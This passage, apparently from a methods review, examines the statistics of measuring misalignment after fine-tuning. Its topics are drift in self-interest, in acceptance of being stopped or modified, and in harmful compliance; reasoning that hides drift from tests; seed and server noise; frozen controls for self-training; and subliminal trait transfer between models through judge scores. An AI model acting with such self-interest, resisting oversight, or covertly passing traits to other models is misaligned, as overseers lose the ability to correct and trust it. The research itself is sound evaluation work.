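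These models serve as positive controls, which are cases where a test should find an effect. The worked example added shifts to finished scores, whereas training on harmful data changes the model itself, so these controls also test the prompts and the judge. However, there is no independent measure of how many points 75% harmful data should shift a model's answers. The doses can therefore confirm that the measured change grows with the amount of harmful data, but not that a measured change of 12 points is accurate.

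The method comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which tests how much worse a model's answers become when engineers make it cheaper to run. Its positive controls were two modifications known to lower scores by 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. Under the new test conditions, they lowered scores by 1.07 and 1.67 points, which preserved their order but did not match the known sizes.

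### A reference that has also had fine-tuning

Kaplan defines drift as a fine-tuned model's percentage of aligned answers minus a reference model's percentage. Drift is negative when the fine-tuned model gives aligned answers less often than the reference. The reference is the 0% model, which he fine-tuned only on correct advice. Comparing with the original model would mix the effect of the harmful answers with the effect of fine-tuning in general.

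The general effect of fine-tuning can be large. With reasoning on, the original Qwen refused 87.1% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for the 0% model, trained only on correct advice, and 62.3% for the 100% model, trained only on harmful advice. Someone comparing the 100% model only with the original would attribute the whole 24.8-point drop to harmful advice, although about a third of it also appears after training on correct advice. That third is within the noise, but with reasoning off, correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate by 31 points, and it lowered Llama's by 19.

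In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with 10 to 90% correct answers, but the 100% point in their charts is the original model, not a model fine-tuned on fully correct data. Any effect of fine-tuning itself therefore looks like an effect of the last 10% of incorrect data. This may partly explain why even their models trained on 90% correct data rarely matched the original.

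### Thirty stems, not 360 answers

The test has three sets of questions, which Kaplan calls batteries. The first measures self-interest, for example whether the model turns down resources that its task doesn't require. The second measures whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two batteries has 30 stems, or basic questions, with six paraphrases per stem. Every model answers each paraphrase twice, so it gives 360 answers per battery. The third battery has 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate language model classifies each answer as aligned or not.

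Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run covering seven behaviours. The overall score hardly changed in that run (−2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4), but self-interest fell by about 18 points. Picking the behaviours with the largest changes tends to exaggerate those changes, so he wrote new stems for the main experiments, in which self-interest fell by 12 points.

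A model that answers one version of a question well will usually answer the other versions well too, so six paraphrases carry less information than six unrelated questions. Kaplan's bootstrap therefore draws 30 stems with replacement and keeps all the answers to each drawn stem together. If a stem has m answers and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

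With twelve answers per stem, a correlation of only 0.18 triples the variance. Kaplan's largest design effect was 3.0, for Qwen at the 100% dose with reasoning off. In that case, the 360 answers carried about as much information as 120 independent ones, and treating them as independent would have made the standard error 42% too small. Resampling paraphrases would also limit the interval to other wordings of the same 30 questions.

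Thirty is still a small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that bootstrap and normal-theory intervals were both too narrow. Even with 100 questions, normal-theory 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse for scores near 0 or 100%, because the estimated uncertainty is zero when a model gets every question right. Kaplan's stem averages are less coarse than single right-or-wrong answers, but Qwen's 0% model gives the aligned self-interest answer 97% of the time with reasoning on, so a few stems determine the width of the interval.

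Detecting changes in rare behaviours takes far more answers. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9%, as in the opening example, takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model for 80% power. A design effect of 3 would raise this to 12,000 per model, and the test would still compare only two finished models.

### Where the 2.8 comes from

Kaplan's minimum detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors, which adds the 1.96 for the 5% threshold to the 0.84 for 80% power in the worked example. Bloom (1995) calculated the same quantity for evaluations of social programmes, but used a one-sided test, which lowers the threshold to 1.65 and the total to about 2.5. A developer who decides in advance to test only for a change for the worse could use the lower figure.

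| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 0% against original | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% against original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

For self-interest, the minimum detectable drift is about 3 percentage points in Qwen with reasoning on. For the less consistent models, Qwen with reasoning off and Llama, it is about 6.5 to 11 points on the two paraphrased batteries. On the harmful requests, it is 11 to 23 points across all of Kaplan's comparisons.

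Much of the difference comes from each model's starting rate. A yes-or-no score varies most near 50%, and the aligned rate on self-interest is about 95% for Qwen with reasoning on, 85% with reasoning off and 63% for Llama. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so for the less consistent models, detecting 5 points takes between 30 × (6.5/5)² ≈ 50 and 30 × (10.8/5)² ≈ 140 stems. A better classifier would barely help, because the current one contributes only 2 to 16% of the variability in a self-interest comparison.

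An estimate below the minimum detectable drift can still be statistically significant, as MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains, because it only has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, about 70% of that minimum. With reasoning off, the minimum was 6.5 points, and Qwen's 0% model scored 5.0 points higher on self-interest than the original model, with an interval from 0.6 to 9.4. Such a result deserves some suspicion, and this difference disappeared in a later check.

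### The same weights with reasoning on and off

| Dose | Self-interest drift: Qwen with reasoning | Self-interest drift: Qwen without reasoning | Self-interest drift: Llama | Harmful medical answers: Qwen with reasoning | Harmful medical answers: Qwen without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
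| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seems to drift little until harmful data makes up almost the whole training set. At 75% harmful data, the drift is −1.2 points (interval −3.2 to +1.4). With reasoning off, the drift for the same weights is −30.4 points, so training had changed the model in a way that a test with reasoning on could not detect.

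A short stretch of reasoning hides most of the drift. Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and made the 75% model answer. The drift was −20.9 points with no reasoning, −4.7 after 256 tokens and −1.7 after 1,024. In a separate run, 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence shrank the drift from −22.9 to about −15, but the evidence for this weaker effect is uncertain. The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so the model was not writing out harmful plans and then giving a harmless reply.

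The drift is smaller with reasoning on partly because reasoning pushes scores towards 100%, leaving little room for differences. With reasoning off, the 75% dose cut aligned answers from 87.8% to 57.4%, which divides the odds of an aligned answer by 5.3. With reasoning on, the 0% model starts at 96.6%, and dividing those odds by 5.3 would give 84.2%, a drop of 12 points. The smaller drift of 20.9 points would instead imply a drop of about 6.5 points. Kaplan measured a drop of 1.2 points. The ceiling therefore explains a good part of the difference, but how much the reasoning itself adds is uncertain.

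The null result at 75% also depends on how Kaplan handled unfinished answers. The main experiments discarded replies that reached 8,000 tokens without an answer and asked again. When he instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, he found a drift of −4.4 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

A null result therefore holds only for the setting in which the model was tested, including whether reasoning was on and the kind of prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on recipes that were harmless except for some poisonous fish dishes. Prompts with cues related to the harmful recipes produced misaligned answers that ordinary questions had not revealed. But reasoning does not hide every kind of change. *TrustMI* (2026) altered the internal activity of the same Qwen model while it ran, without fine-tuning it. With reasoning on, the effect on harmful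 tasks persisted, while the performance loss on harmless tasks shrank from 14.6 to 5.0 points.

### What the null test leaves out

Kaplan's null test compares the two sets of answers from each model. Any difference must come from chance, because the weights, questions and classifier are the same. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 models and settings, the 5% expected. This is good evidence that the intervals account for the randomness in sampling answers. But the test never retrains a model, so it doesn't measure variation between training seeds.

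The evidence on seed variance comes from three fine-tunes that were each run twice: Qwen at 75% and 100%, and Llama at 100%. For Qwen with reasoning on, the two runs gave −1.2 and −2.3 points at 75%, and −12.1 and −12.4 at 100%. Llama's two runs gave −30.6 and −25.3. Kaplan correctly notes that each pair agrees within its intervals, but the intervals are so wide that the seed standard deviation could still be several points.

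The dose series also suggests that seed variance is small with reasoning on. In that setting, seven Qwen runs with 1 to 75% harmful data show almost no drift, so they are nearly repeats of the 0% recipe. Their drifts have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about what random sampling of the answers would produce by itself. However, the scores are close to the ceiling and have little room to vary. Kaplan's tables give the scores of the second Qwen seeds only with reasoning on, where the effects are smallest.

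To cover new training runs, the minimum detectable drift needs a seed term like the one that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* adds to its intervals:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × √(SE² + σ²(1/n_C + 1/n_T)),

where SE is the standard error from resampling stems, σ is the seed standard deviation, and n_C and n_T are the numbers of control and changed runs. Kaplan mostly has one run of each. For his 75% comparison with reasoning on and his 25% comparison with reasoning off, the formula gives the following values, in points.

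| Assumed seed standard deviation | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 17.7 |

The first row gives Kaplan's published figures. Adding stems reduces only the SE, not the variation between seeds. If the seed standard deviation were 2 points, one run per arm could not detect a drift smaller than 7.9 points with 80% power, however many stems were used. The estimate of 50 to 140 stems for a 5-point drift therefore applies only to a comparison of two particular models.

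His readings of the models' internal activity show how misleading the narrower error bars can be. He measured how far fine-tuning moved each model along directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. Resampling the test prompts changed these readings by 1 to 3%, but retraining with a new seed changed the power-seeking reading by 16% of the total shift at the 100% dose. The 25% dose moved that reading by only 20% of the same total, which is hard to distinguish from seed variation in a single run.

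### Differences between servers

The original Qwen model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances (separate sessions on rented machines). In one comparison, the model scored 2.8 points lower in the later session, with an interval entirely below zero (−5.6 to −0.3), although the weights were identical. The difference nearly disappeared when Kaplan excluded answers that took no position on the question.

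Server shifts matter most for the dose series with reasoning on, which compares models from different sessions. He concludes that the drift at the 75% dose is within 3 points of zero, but a server shift could have hidden a further 3 points. The comparisons with reasoning off and those for Llama avoid this problem because both models in each comparison ran on the same server.

Repeated measurements of the same two models also varied considerably. Without reasoning, the 75% model was 30.4 points below the 0% model in one experiment, 20.9 in another and 22.9 in a third. A range of 20 to 30 points is a safer description of this drift than the first figure alone.

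### Which effects are large enough

The drift with reasoning off survives these objections. Even if it is only 20.9 points, seed variation would need a standard deviation of more than 7 points to produce a gap that large between two single runs 5% of the time. The order of the results is further evidence, with each run counted as one observation. The six Qwen runs, from 0 to 100% harmful data, fell exactly in order of dose. If harmful data had no effect, all 720 possible orders would be equally likely, so the chance of this one would be 1 in 720.

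An unusual 0% run could exaggerate every drift, since all the comparisons share it. But with reasoning off, the 100% model also scored 38 points below the original Qwen. For Llama, a model fine-tuned on prudent financial advice scored within 1.4 points of the 0% medical model, so that 0% model is unlikely to be an outlier.

A 3-point server shift also could not explain the drift at high doses with reasoning on. All five runs with at least 90% harmful data drifted by 8.7 to 13.6 points, while none of the seven with 75% or less drifted by more than 2.3. The dose at which the drift begins is less certain because the 90, 95 and 99% doses had one run each. That dose also varies with the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o became misaligned when incorrect health advice made up 25% of the data, whereas insecure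 code had to make up 75%.

The evidence for several smaller effects is weak. When Kaplan excluded answers that took no position, the 5-point gain of Qwen's 0% model with reasoning off fell to 2.5 points, and its interval included zero. The same check reduced the effect of risky financial advice on Qwen with reasoning on from 6.1 to 4.5 points, and that interval also included zero. The financial effect on Llama, about 41 points, remained. The 4.7-point drift at 25% with reasoning off was never significant. The 4.4-point drift with 4,096 tokens of reasoning was significant for that pair of models, but a seed standard deviation of 1 or 2 points would make it weak evidence about the recipe.

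Kaplan's earlier paper contains a stricter null test. The test samples the original model twice and also runs a modified version that should give statistically identical output but passes through all the new software. This exposed two programming defects that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. The closest equivalent for fine-tuning is to train the 0% recipe again with a new seed and measure the new model's drift from the first 0% model. Kaplan repeated three of the harmful fine-tunes but not the 0% fine-tune, on which nearly all his drift figures depend.

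## Self-training measured against a model that never trained

Kaplan's null test compares two sets of answers from the same weights. *Phantom Gains* (August 2026) applies this idea to self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The paper puts an untrained copy of the model, the frozen control, through the same evaluations as the trained models.

The study trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA in three rounds of 256 mathematics problems each. In the STaR arm, the model wrote several solutions to each problem and trained on one that reached the known correct answer. In the majority-vote arm, it had no answer key, so it solved each problem eight times and trained on a solution that reached its most common answer. In the distillation arm, it trained on correct solutions from a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This arm was the positive control, because a stronger teacher should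 be able to teach the model something new.

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems, so the researchers counted the problems that each model gained and lost. Noise easily distorts these counts. When the frozen model answered 200 problems from a standard test twice at temperature 0, it seemed to lose nine problems and gain six between the two runs. In a separate check, 16 verdicts changed when the researchers sent 64 requests at a time, and only four when they sent one at a time, so most of the changes came from the batching effects described in the background. When the researchers instead scored each problem by the share of correct answers in 128 attempts, only one apparent loss and no gains remained.

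### Newly reached problems

*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. The benchmark consists of problems that models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. A model "reaches" a problem if at least one of its k answers is correct, and the expansion rate is the share of problems the model reaches only after training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues count any expansion rate above zero as a success.

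*Phantom Gains* uses 128 attempts and this version of the statistic:

expansion rate = problems with 0 correct answers before and at least m after / problems with 0 correct answers before,

where the usual rule is m = 1. The test was 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In its first evaluation, the frozen model gave no correct answer to 25 of them. In its second, it solved seven of those 25. Its expansion rate was therefore 7/25, or 0.280, although it had learned nothing.

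A model that fails a problem 128 times could still have a success rate of up to 2.3% per attempt (with 95% confidence). If the success rate is q, the chance of no correct answer in k attempts is (1 − q)^k, and the chance of at least one in the next k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 0.54% and k = 128, both chances are one half. Such a problem looks unsolvable in half of all evaluations, and the next evaluation of the same model then has an even chance of making it look newly learned. Making more attempts only lowers the success rate at which this happens, to about 0.07% for 1,024 attempts.

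One of the seven problems involved a probability with 32,768 possible outcomes. The untrained model typically divided by 32,767. In its second evaluation it used the right number once in 128 attempts, while the distilled model solved the problem 49 times. With m = 1, the expansion rate counts these two results as the same success.

### A repair that worked on one comparison

Each of the seven false expansions rested on a single correct answer. Requiring two correct answers (m = 2) therefore reduces the frozen model's rate to 0/25, but anyone who picks this threshold after seeing those seven cases is bound to get zero on the same data. Twenty-five problems are also too few to show that the true rate is zero. If it were 6%, a single comparison would still find no false expansions about a fifth of the time.

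The researchers already had the data for a better estimate. Each arm began with a baseline evaluation of the untrained model, and all the arms started from the same weights, so these evaluations were repeated measurements of one model. The AIME experiments included eleven of these evaluations. Treating any one as "before" and any other as "after" gives 11 × 10 = 110 comparisons without generating any new answers.

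| Correct answers required | Frozen model, one comparison | Frozen model, 110 comparisons | Range over the 110 | Majority vote | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.176 | 0 to 0.364 | 0.143 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0 to 0.136 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0 to 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0 to 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.364 |

The majority-vote model in this table was trained on the AIME problems themselves, without their answers. With m = 2, its rate of 0.048 is below the null of 0.058, so it is not evidence of expansion, though it would look like a small real expansion against a null of zero. Distillation's rate is far above the highest frozen-model result in every row.

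The 110 comparisons are not independent, because each evaluation takes part in 20 of them. If the frozen model got a few lucky answers in one evaluation, the expansion rate rises in all ten comparisons that use that evaluation as "after". The researchers' bootstrap therefore resamples whole evaluations rather than individual comparisons, and gives an interval of 0.038 to 0.078 for the null at m = 2. As in the worked example, an interval bootstrapped from so few evaluations tends to be a little too narrow. It also applies only to these 60 problems; on the 200 problems from the other test, the null at m = 2 was 0.128.

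### How many baselines a null needs

A study with three arms and a frozen control would have about four evaluations of the untrained model. To test whether four are enough, the researchers recalculated the null at m = 2 from every possible subset of their eleven evaluations.

| Evaluations used | Lowest null | Highest null |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.098 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.078 |
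| 9 | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| 11 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

An unlucky set of four would give a null of 0.022, making the majority-vote model's 0.048 look like more than twice the noise. Every subset of nine gives a value within 0.02 of the value from all eleven, which the researchers treat as sufficient.

The table makes larger sets look more precise than they are, because the subsets overlap. Any nine of the eleven evaluations make up most of the full set, and the spread in the last row is zero only because there is one way to choose all eleven. For a simple average, nine fresh evaluations would vary √(11/2), or 2.3, times as much as these subsets of nine. For four evaluations the factor is only √(11/7), or 1.25. The expansion rate is not quite a simple average, but the bootstrap shows that even the estimate from all eleven is uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction. Nine evaluations are therefore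 closer to the minimum for this statistic than to the number needed to make the null exact.

Calculating the null instead of measuring it does not avoid the difficulty. The researchers estimated each problem's success rate from all 1,408 baseline attempts and calculated an expected expansion rate of 0.044 at m = 2. They consider this too low, because the calculation assumes that a problem with no successes in 1,408 attempts will never be solved later. The argument is sound, but 0.044 is inside the interval for the measured null, so the two figures do not clearly disagree.

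In *Trace Evolution Bench*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions while the model's weights stay fixed. Using DeepSeek v4 Pro, they ran an agent with no updates four times on the same 40 programming tasks under each of three seeds. The gap between its highest and lowest scores was 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points for the three seeds. They count an update method as an improvement if its gain exceeds the unchanged agent's gain by more than this gap, so each threshold is based on only four evaluations.

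If scores are normally distributed, a result would pass that test by chance about one time in six. Seven of nine DeepSeek results passed, far more than expected by chance. However, the nine results share three control series, and the unchanged agent's score happened to fall in all three, by 6.7 points on average. That fall accounts for more than half of the methods' average advantage of 11.1 points. With two other models, only three results passed.

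### One test per problem

Because no low threshold gave a null of zero, *Phantom Gains* replaces the expansion rate with a separate test for each problem. It pools the eleven baseline evaluations, which gives 1,408 attempts per problem, and uses Fisher's exact test to check whether the trained model's 128 attempts contain a higher proportion of correct answers than the pool.

Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts and the trained model solved it twice in 128. If training had no effect, the two correct answers could be any two of the 1,536. The chance that both are among the trained model's attempts is

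128/1,536 × 127/1,535 = 0.007.

One correct answer would give 0.083, which is weak evidence. The number of correct answers needed depends on the amount of baseline data. With a single baseline evaluation of 128 attempts, it would take seven correct answers to reach similar strength.

Sixty tests at the 5% level would produce up to three false alarms on average, so the researchers apply a correction that keeps the expected share of detections that are false to at most 5%. To check the whole procedure, they held out each baseline evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model. None of the eleven produced a detection, but they point out that this result is still compatible with a false alarm in up to 24% of evaluations.

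They then compared the arms on the AIME problems, this time giving every arm the same stream of training problems. "Rare" problems are the 22 that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Arm | Seed | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems improved, of 60 | Rare problems improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | +3.3 | 19 | 2 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −1.5 | 4 | 1 |
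| Majority vote | 2 | +0.7 | 4 | 0 |
| STaR | 0 | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Distillation | 0 | +13.0 | 36 | 10 |
| Distillation | 1 | +14.7 | 37 | 11 |
| Distillation | 2 | +15.8 | 33 | 8 |

Distillation improved many more rare problems than self-training did, under every seed. The evidence for entirely new abilities is much weaker. Of the ten problems the untrained model never solved, distillation improved five across all seeds and the self-training arms together improved two, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35).

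### A safety finding from ten prompts

The researchers also tested whether self-training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. On ten prompts, the STaR model's refusal rate fell by 10 points, in line with earlier reports that self-training weakens safety. They then wrote a larger test of 50 prompts, with four sampled answers to each, and ran it three times on the same stored models.

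| Arm | First test (points) | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Majority vote | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

The larger test did not confirm the drop for STaR. It showed a new drop for majority voting, with an interval of −19.6 to −3.4 points in the second test, but the other two tests found almost no change. Since the models and prompts were the same each time, the difference between the results came from the sampled answers. A team that ran only the second test would have had a statistically significant safety finding.

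With four answers per prompt, the design effect was between 1.8 and 2.8, and the minimum detectable effect was about 11 points. The researchers conclude that any real change is smaller than that, which is slightly too strong because a test with 80% power misses an effect of that size one time in five. They are right that the result does not show that self-training is safe. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 50 × (11/5)² ≈ 240 prompts, and more answers to the same 50 would not be enough.

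### Three seeds and two rankings

In the AIME table, majority voting improved 19 problems with one seed and four with each of the others. The frozen control is evidence that most of those 19 improvements are real for that particular model, but it does not show that another run of the same recipe would improve only four.

The seed also changed which self-training method looked better. To study losses, the researchers assembled 1,163 problems that the model solved about half the time and trained one run per method. They measured the damage by dividing the number of problems lost by the number gained. The ratio was 0.61 for majority voting and 0.71 for STaR, so majority voting looked slightly less destructive, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.41). They then trained two more seeds of each method and compared all three seeds per method on 175 of the problems.

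| Seed | STaR, lost / gained | Ratio | Majority vote, lost / gained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 / 27 | 0.70 | 11 / 20 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 17 / 23 | 0.74 | 29 / 19 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 10 / 22 | 0.45 | 24 / 18 | 1.33 |

Both new seeds reversed the ranking. Pooling the problems from these seeds gives a p-value of 0.0076 in favour of STaR, but the researchers do not rely on it because it treats problems, rather than runs, as the observations, and there are only two runs per method.

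They also point out that a bootstrap over problems gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79 for majority voting's ratio on the first seed, while the ratios across seeds spread about three times as widely. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the seed, because the bootstrap used 1,163 problems and the seeds were compared on 175, where a ratio of two small counts is much noisier. If each gained or lost problem were an independent event, three runs with the same underlying ratio would differ this much about 7% of the time. Accuracy gives clearer evidence of a seed effect. It changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in the three majority-vote runs, which is far more than random sampling of answers can explain.

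A reinforcement learning version of majority voting was even less predictable. The three runs used different seeds but the same problems in the same order, and all three models ended up repeating themselves endlessly on AIME. The repetition set in after the first round of training in one run, after the second in another and after the third in the last.

### What a frozen model cannot measure

Accuracy on the 175 problems is an average over 175 × 128 = 22,400 answers. The standard deviation from sampling is at most √(0.25/22,400), or 0.33 percentage points, for one evaluation and 0.47 points for the difference between two. A null threshold based only on this noise would be about 0.9 points. All three majority-vote runs changed accuracy by more than this, so a researcher whose only control was a frozen model would report a real gain after the first run and a real loss after either of the others.

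For the models themselves, each of those reports would be correct on these problems. For the method, they contradict each other. When a trained model is compared with its untrained starting point,

variance of the measured change = seed variance + evaluation variance before + evaluation variance after.

Repeated evaluations of a frozen model measure only the evaluation variances. Measuring the variance between training runs requires retraining, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one Greek recipe under three seeds. With each run as one observation, majority voting changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, with a t-based 95% interval from −8.7 to +8.8. STaR's gains of 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points give an interval from 4.2 to 7.9, so three runs are enough to show that it helps on these problems.

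The frozen control is still needed when training is repeated with different seeds. If two arms both had an expansion rate of 0.17 under every seed, comparing runs would show only that the rate was stable. The frozen control shows that an untrained model gets the same score. It can also show whether evaluation noise is large enough to justify collecting more answers.

The frozen model must go through as many evaluations as the trained ones, because each extra evaluation is another chance for noise to change a problem's status. When the researchers evaluated the frozen model twice on the 1,163 problems, it gained four and lost five. The trained models had four evaluations each, and matching that number raised the frozen model's median to ten gains and eight losses. STaR lost 106 problems and majority voting lost 88, far more than the frozen model lost with either two or four evaluations.

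Some measurement errors appear only when training changes how a model writes, so testing a frozen model cannot reveal them. On the same problems, distillation seemed to cause the most losses of any method, with 177. The distilled model had picked up its teacher's long-winded style, so more of its answers hit the 2,048-token limit. The share cut off rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after the first round. Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5% by the end of training, although answers to easier problems may have been more likely to finish. Retraining with new seeds could easily repeat the error, because every run would learn from the same teacher. The researchers found it by recording how often answers were cut off at each stage of training.

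## Trait transfer through a judge's scores: matched seeds and many tests

In subliminal learning, a student model trained on a teacher model's output picks up one of the teacher's traits, such as a preference for an animal. This happens even though the output is unrelated to the trait and a filter has removed every reference to it. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used five fine-tuning seeds per trait and found the effect in two open models and almost no trace of it in a third.

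In their October preprint *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a trait can also pass from one model to another through scores alone. The student model trains only on its own output, and receives only one number per answer from the judge model. The effect is smaller than the usual difference between two runs, so they needed many runs to detect it.

### Pairs of runs

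The student writes lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. The judge is a copy of the same model, given a favourite animal by an instruction ("You love elephants") or by fine-tuning. It scores each list by the log-probability it assigns to that list. The student writes eight lists for each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The rules ban the animals' names, and number lists can't contain letters.

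This training also shifts the student's animal preferences for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore train students in pairs. Both start from the same weights and use the same prompts, but one has a judge that prefers, for example, sloths and the other a judge that prefers lemurs. The preference score is the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 questions. After 80 training steps,

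transfer = (change in score under the sloth judge − change under the lemur judge) / 2.

In one experiment, the average change over eight pairs was −0.59 for the students with the sloth judge and −0.77 for the other group. Both groups moved towards lemurs, but the students with the sloth judge moved less, so the transfer was +0.09. Comparing these students only with their starting point would have suggested that the sloth judge reduced their preference for sloths.

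Kim and Choi call each combination of student model, type of judge, type of list and animal pair a cell. Two student models with one to two billion weights, two types of judge, two types of list and six animal pairs make 48 cells. Kim and Choi dropped two cells in which the untrained student usually broke the rules for lists. The other 46 cells each have between 8 and 28 pairs of training runs, for a total of more than 1,400 runs.

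Kim and Choi count transfer as established in 18 cells, always in the judge's direction. The effects range from 0.011 to 0.082 and average 0.035. At the average, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the two students by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or 1.07. If one student chose each animal half the time, the other would choose the judge's favourite about 51.7% of the time. Kim and Choi also sampled actual answers in twelve cells. The choice of animal seemed to shift in two of them, but neither change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

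### The sign-flip test

Suppose eight pairs give transfers of 7, 4, −2, 9, 1, 5, 3 and 6 hundredths. The sign-flip test works as follows.

1. Add up the eight transfers, which gives 33.
2. Assume that the judge's favourite animal makes no difference. The labels within each pair are then arbitrary, and swapping them would only change the sign of that pair's transfer.
3. List all patterns of plus and minus signs for the eight numbers. There are 2⁸ = 256, all equally likely under this assumption.
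4. Count the patterns with a sum of at least 33. There are three: the real one, the one with no minus signs (37), and the one where only the 1 is negative (35).
5. Divide by the number of patterns. The one-sided p-value is 3/256, or 0.012, and the two-sided one is twice that.

The p-value depends on the sizes of the transfers as well as their signs. If the transfer of size 9 were negative instead of the one of size 2, seven of the eight pairs would still favour the judge's animal, but 31 sign patterns would give a sum at least as large as the observed one, and the one-sided p-value would be 0.12.

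The smallest possible one-sided p-value with eight pairs is 1/256, or 0.004, which occurs when transfer is positive in every pair. Removing a pair doubles this minimum.

| Pairs | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six pairs. An unpaired permutation test needs fewer runs, since it can reach p = 0.029 with four per arm.

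### Why eight pairs were often too few

Kim and Choi trained more pairs in 35 cells, and some results changed substantially. In one cell, the first eight pairs had an average transfer of +0.021 and the next twelve had −0.002. In another, the first eight gave +0.018 (p = 0.28) and the next eight +0.091 (p = 0.008).

The minimum detectable effect for n pairs is roughly 2.8 times the standard deviation of the transfer, divided by √n. The median standard deviation between pairs was 0.046 for the Llama student and 0.018 for the Qwen student. A single test can therefore detect an effect of about 0.046 in Llama and 0.018 in Qwen with eight pairs, or about 0.032 and 0.013 with 16 pairs. Eight pairs would usually miss an average-sized effect of 0.035 in Llama.

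All 18 established cells had at least 16 pairs, while 11 of the other 28 had only 8. One of those 11 had an estimate of +0.030, close to the average effect in the established cells, with an interval from −0.046 to +0.097. As Kim and Choi point out, transfer may well exist in cells where they did not detect it.

Adding pairs only where the first results looked promising would have raised the rate of false alarms. Kim and Choi report that they chose the cells for the additional pairs partly because a measurement taken before training suggested low power, and partly because other experiments needed the runs. The additional pairs also support the finding when tested alone, with 11 of the 35 cells passing, all in the judge's direction.

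In two cells, both students of each pair received the average of the two judges' scores, so any difference between the students came from chance. With eight of these null pairs per cell, the average transfer was −0.034 in one cell (p = 0.24) and +0.004 in the other. With the normal scores, it was +0.073 and +0.089, significantly higher in both cells (p = 0.023 and 0.031). This is good evidence that the difference between the judges causes the transfer. Unlike the frozen model in *Phantom Gains*, the null pairs include the variation from retraining. That variation is large enough that the average of −0.034 was as far from zero as the typical established effect. Sixteen null pairs are too few to check how often the test gives false alarms.

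### Forty-six tests at once

If there were no transfer in any of the 46 cells, a one-sided test at the 5% level would still give a positive result in 46 × 0.05 = 2.3 of them on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one positive result would be 91%. Kim and Choi found 22 cells that pass this test in the judge's direction, too many to attribute easily to chance. Two cells pass it in the opposite direction, which is about the number expected by chance.

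This comparison does not show which of the 22 are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of detections that are false. In an invented example, suppose a developer tests five behaviours after one training change and gets these p-values.

| Rank | Behaviour | p-value | p-value × 5 / rank | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
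| 2 | Flattery | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
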